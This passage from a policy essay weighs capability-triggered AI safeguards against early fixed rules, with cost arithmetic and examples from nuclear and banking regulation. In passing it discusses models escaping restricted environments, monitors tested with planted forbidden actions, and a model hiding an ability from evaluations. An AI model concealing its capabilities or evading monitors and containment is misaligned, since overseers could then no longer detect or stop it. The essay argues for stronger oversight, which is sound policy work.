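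The answers are least encouraging for **loss of control**. Anthropic's measure of research progress lags behind events, and most tests of AI research ability focus on software rather than choosing which experiments to run. METR has continued to study the question from outside the company, including in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. But faster research is only one contributor to the danger, and officials would also need to know whether people could still detect and stop a misbehaving model.

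Some companies' thresholds don't fit the risk. Amazon's threshold for automated AI research, which Stelling and colleagues quote, describes a model capable of "replacing human researchers and fully automating" the development of dangerous frontier models. By the time a model can do that, the people who were supposed to oversee the research might have little part in it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if a model crosses a threshold, Amazon's framework calls for withholding it from public deployment until suitable safeguards are in place. That would do little to reduce the risk from a model already doing research inside the company.

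There are so few developers that Kaplow's cost argument does not justify a long rulebook. But the harm could be permanent, and Anthropic declared in November 2026 that its research threshold had been met, so an early-warning trigger would come too late for at least one company. A short list of fixed duties that apply now is the better choice. Developers would have to log what AI systems do in research, monitor those systems, report every escape from a restricted environment, and practise shutting the systems down.

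A trigger for stopping could then depend on how well the safeguards work. An outside team might plant 200 forbidden actions among an AI system's research tasks, and the company would have to suspend that work if its monitors caught fewer than 190. The score would still depend on how closely the planted actions resembled what a misbehaving model would do, but the company could run the test every month without first working out how much AI had accelerated its research.

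### Why triggers may fail

A test can fail to show when a model crosses a threshold. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the test. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a gap equal to more than a year of progress on the current trend. A developer with a trigger at 31 hours couldn't have known from this result whether to act. METR has since introduced harder tasks, but the title of its November 2026 report still describes research-related capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

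A cautious developer can treat an unclear test result as if the model had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. This doesn't help if a model hides an ability, or if someone finds a way to improve the model after release. The chance that at least one developer misses a crossing also grows with the number of developers. If ten companies reach a dangerous level and each has an independent 90 percent chance of noticing, the chance that all ten notice is about 35 percent.

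The rules may also arrive too late. In September 2024, Karnofsky thought the practices behind if-then commitments might be mature enough for formal standards in about two years, after which policymakers could write regulations based on the ones that worked. More than two years later, the November 2026 proposals from Amodei and OpenAI's leaders still lack the necessary details. Karnofsky had warned that if extremely dangerous abilities came within a few years, these commitments might not be ready to contain them.

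A threshold also can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of. Karnofsky accepts this but points out that different threats often call for the same protections, such as keeping the model weights secure. This is a good reply, but also a good argument for requiring those protections from every frontier developer without waiting for a trigger.

These objections make it unwise to rely on triggers alone. They give less support to detailed fixed rules, because a drafter who can't foresee a danger can't write a specific rule against it either.

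### Why early fixed rules may fail

A rule written early can require the wrong thing. Schuett and colleagues give this example of a specific rule: "models must be fine-tuned using reinforcement learning from human feedback". In this method, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. It was then a leading way to make models refuse harmful requests. But their chapter cites research suggesting that altering how a model internally represents harmful behaviour may be more effective. A law that required the older method would have given developers less reason to work on the newer one.

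The United States began regulating nuclear power with detailed rules. Government experts wrote specific requirements for power plants to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptably low. The requirements didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and people also came to see them as too burdensome. From the 1990s, the regulator moved towards principles, which is the reverse of the order that Schuett and colleagues recommend for AI. Nuclear regulators at least began with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators don't have that advantage, so their early rules could easily be worse.

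Koessler and colleagues suggest that setting an acceptable level of risk can avoid locking in safeguards too soon. A law could set the maximum yearly chance of a successful attack and let the safeguards improve over time, but nobody can yet estimate that chance reliably.

Heavy duties on harmless models also encourage evasion. Toner and Fist compare compute thresholds with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. A developer might similarly count its training compute in a way that kept each model below the limit. If the law put heavy duties on large clusters of advanced chips, developers might spread their training over many smaller sites, which officials would find harder to monitor. A rule that burdens harmless models could therefore leave the government knowing less about frontier AI than before.

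### Options in between and what they cost

One compromise is to require developers to test models and prepare safeguards unconditionally, but to switch the safeguards on only when a trigger is met. Developers would build the filters, hire the staff and improve their security before any model needed them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that one original goal of scaling policies was to make developers work urgently on safeguards, partly because falling short would be embarrassing. A duty to prepare would require that work directly instead of relying on embarrassment.

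The main drawback of requiring developers to prepare in advance is that the work may turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose preparation costs $20 million, and an unprepared developer would lose $200 million from a delayed release if its model crossed the capability threshold. Preparation makes commercial sense if the developer thinks the chance of crossing is above 10 percent. A developer that puts the chance at 5 percent will wait, even though the public might lose far more than $200 million if the company released the model anyway. The requirement is most useful in the second case.

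Preparation can also turn into paperwork if the law requires only documents like the roadmap and Risk Reports in Anthropic's policy. A stricter law could require a yearly drill in which the developer switches on its safeguards for a week and an outside team attacks them. The drill would inconvenience some users, but it would reveal a missing filter while the developer still had time to build one.

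Another option is to require every frontier developer to run the same minimum tests and attach triggers to the results. In 2023, Toner and Fist thought it was too early to write particular tests into law because experts hadn't agreed on a set. They suggested making developers report the tests they already ran, then requiring the best of them. A public registry of frontier models could start this process and help a regulator build expertise.

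Common tests make results easier to compare, but they may underestimate some models because the best way to bring out an ability can differ between models. Schuett and colleagues expect each developer to know most about its own models. A drafter can reduce this problem by requiring further action when a model scores high, but not clearing a model because it scores low. The developer would still have to run its own, more demanding tests. The regulator would have to pay for new questions and keep them secret, and smaller developers would have to pay for the common tests even though their models might be too weak to show the ability being tested.

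A regulator can also replace a trigger with a fixed rule once most new models have the ability. Suppose 20 new models appear each year, a proper trial costs $2 million per model, and safeguards cost $5 million per model. Testing all 20 costs $40 million. If only two have the ability, testing is worthwhile because it avoids spending $90 million on safeguards for the other 18. If 18 have it, the regulator could skip the trials and require safeguards on every model, which would waste only $10 million on the two that don't need them. With these figures, the fixed rule is cheaper once more than 12 of the 20 models have the ability.

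Somebody has to decide when that point has come, and a regulator that stops testing will find it harder to notice when models need stronger safeguards. Developers should therefore keep testing for the next, higher threshold. The fixed rule also needs an expiry date, because filters on the remaining services will stop fewer attackers if anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards. In that case, the government may do better to restrict materials and services that a weapon-maker needs. Karnofsky mentions restricting DNA synthesis (making genetic material to order) as one possibility.

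Small developers could find the new rule expensive, particularly if they make specialised models that lack the dangerous ability. Toner and Fist describe a way to handle this from American copyright law, which exposes many companies to liability but protects those that can show they acted responsibly, for instance by removing infringing material when someone complains. An AI regulator could similarly presume that every new frontier model has the ability and exempt any developer that proves otherwise. A developer would then pay for the test only if it expected to save more on safeguards.
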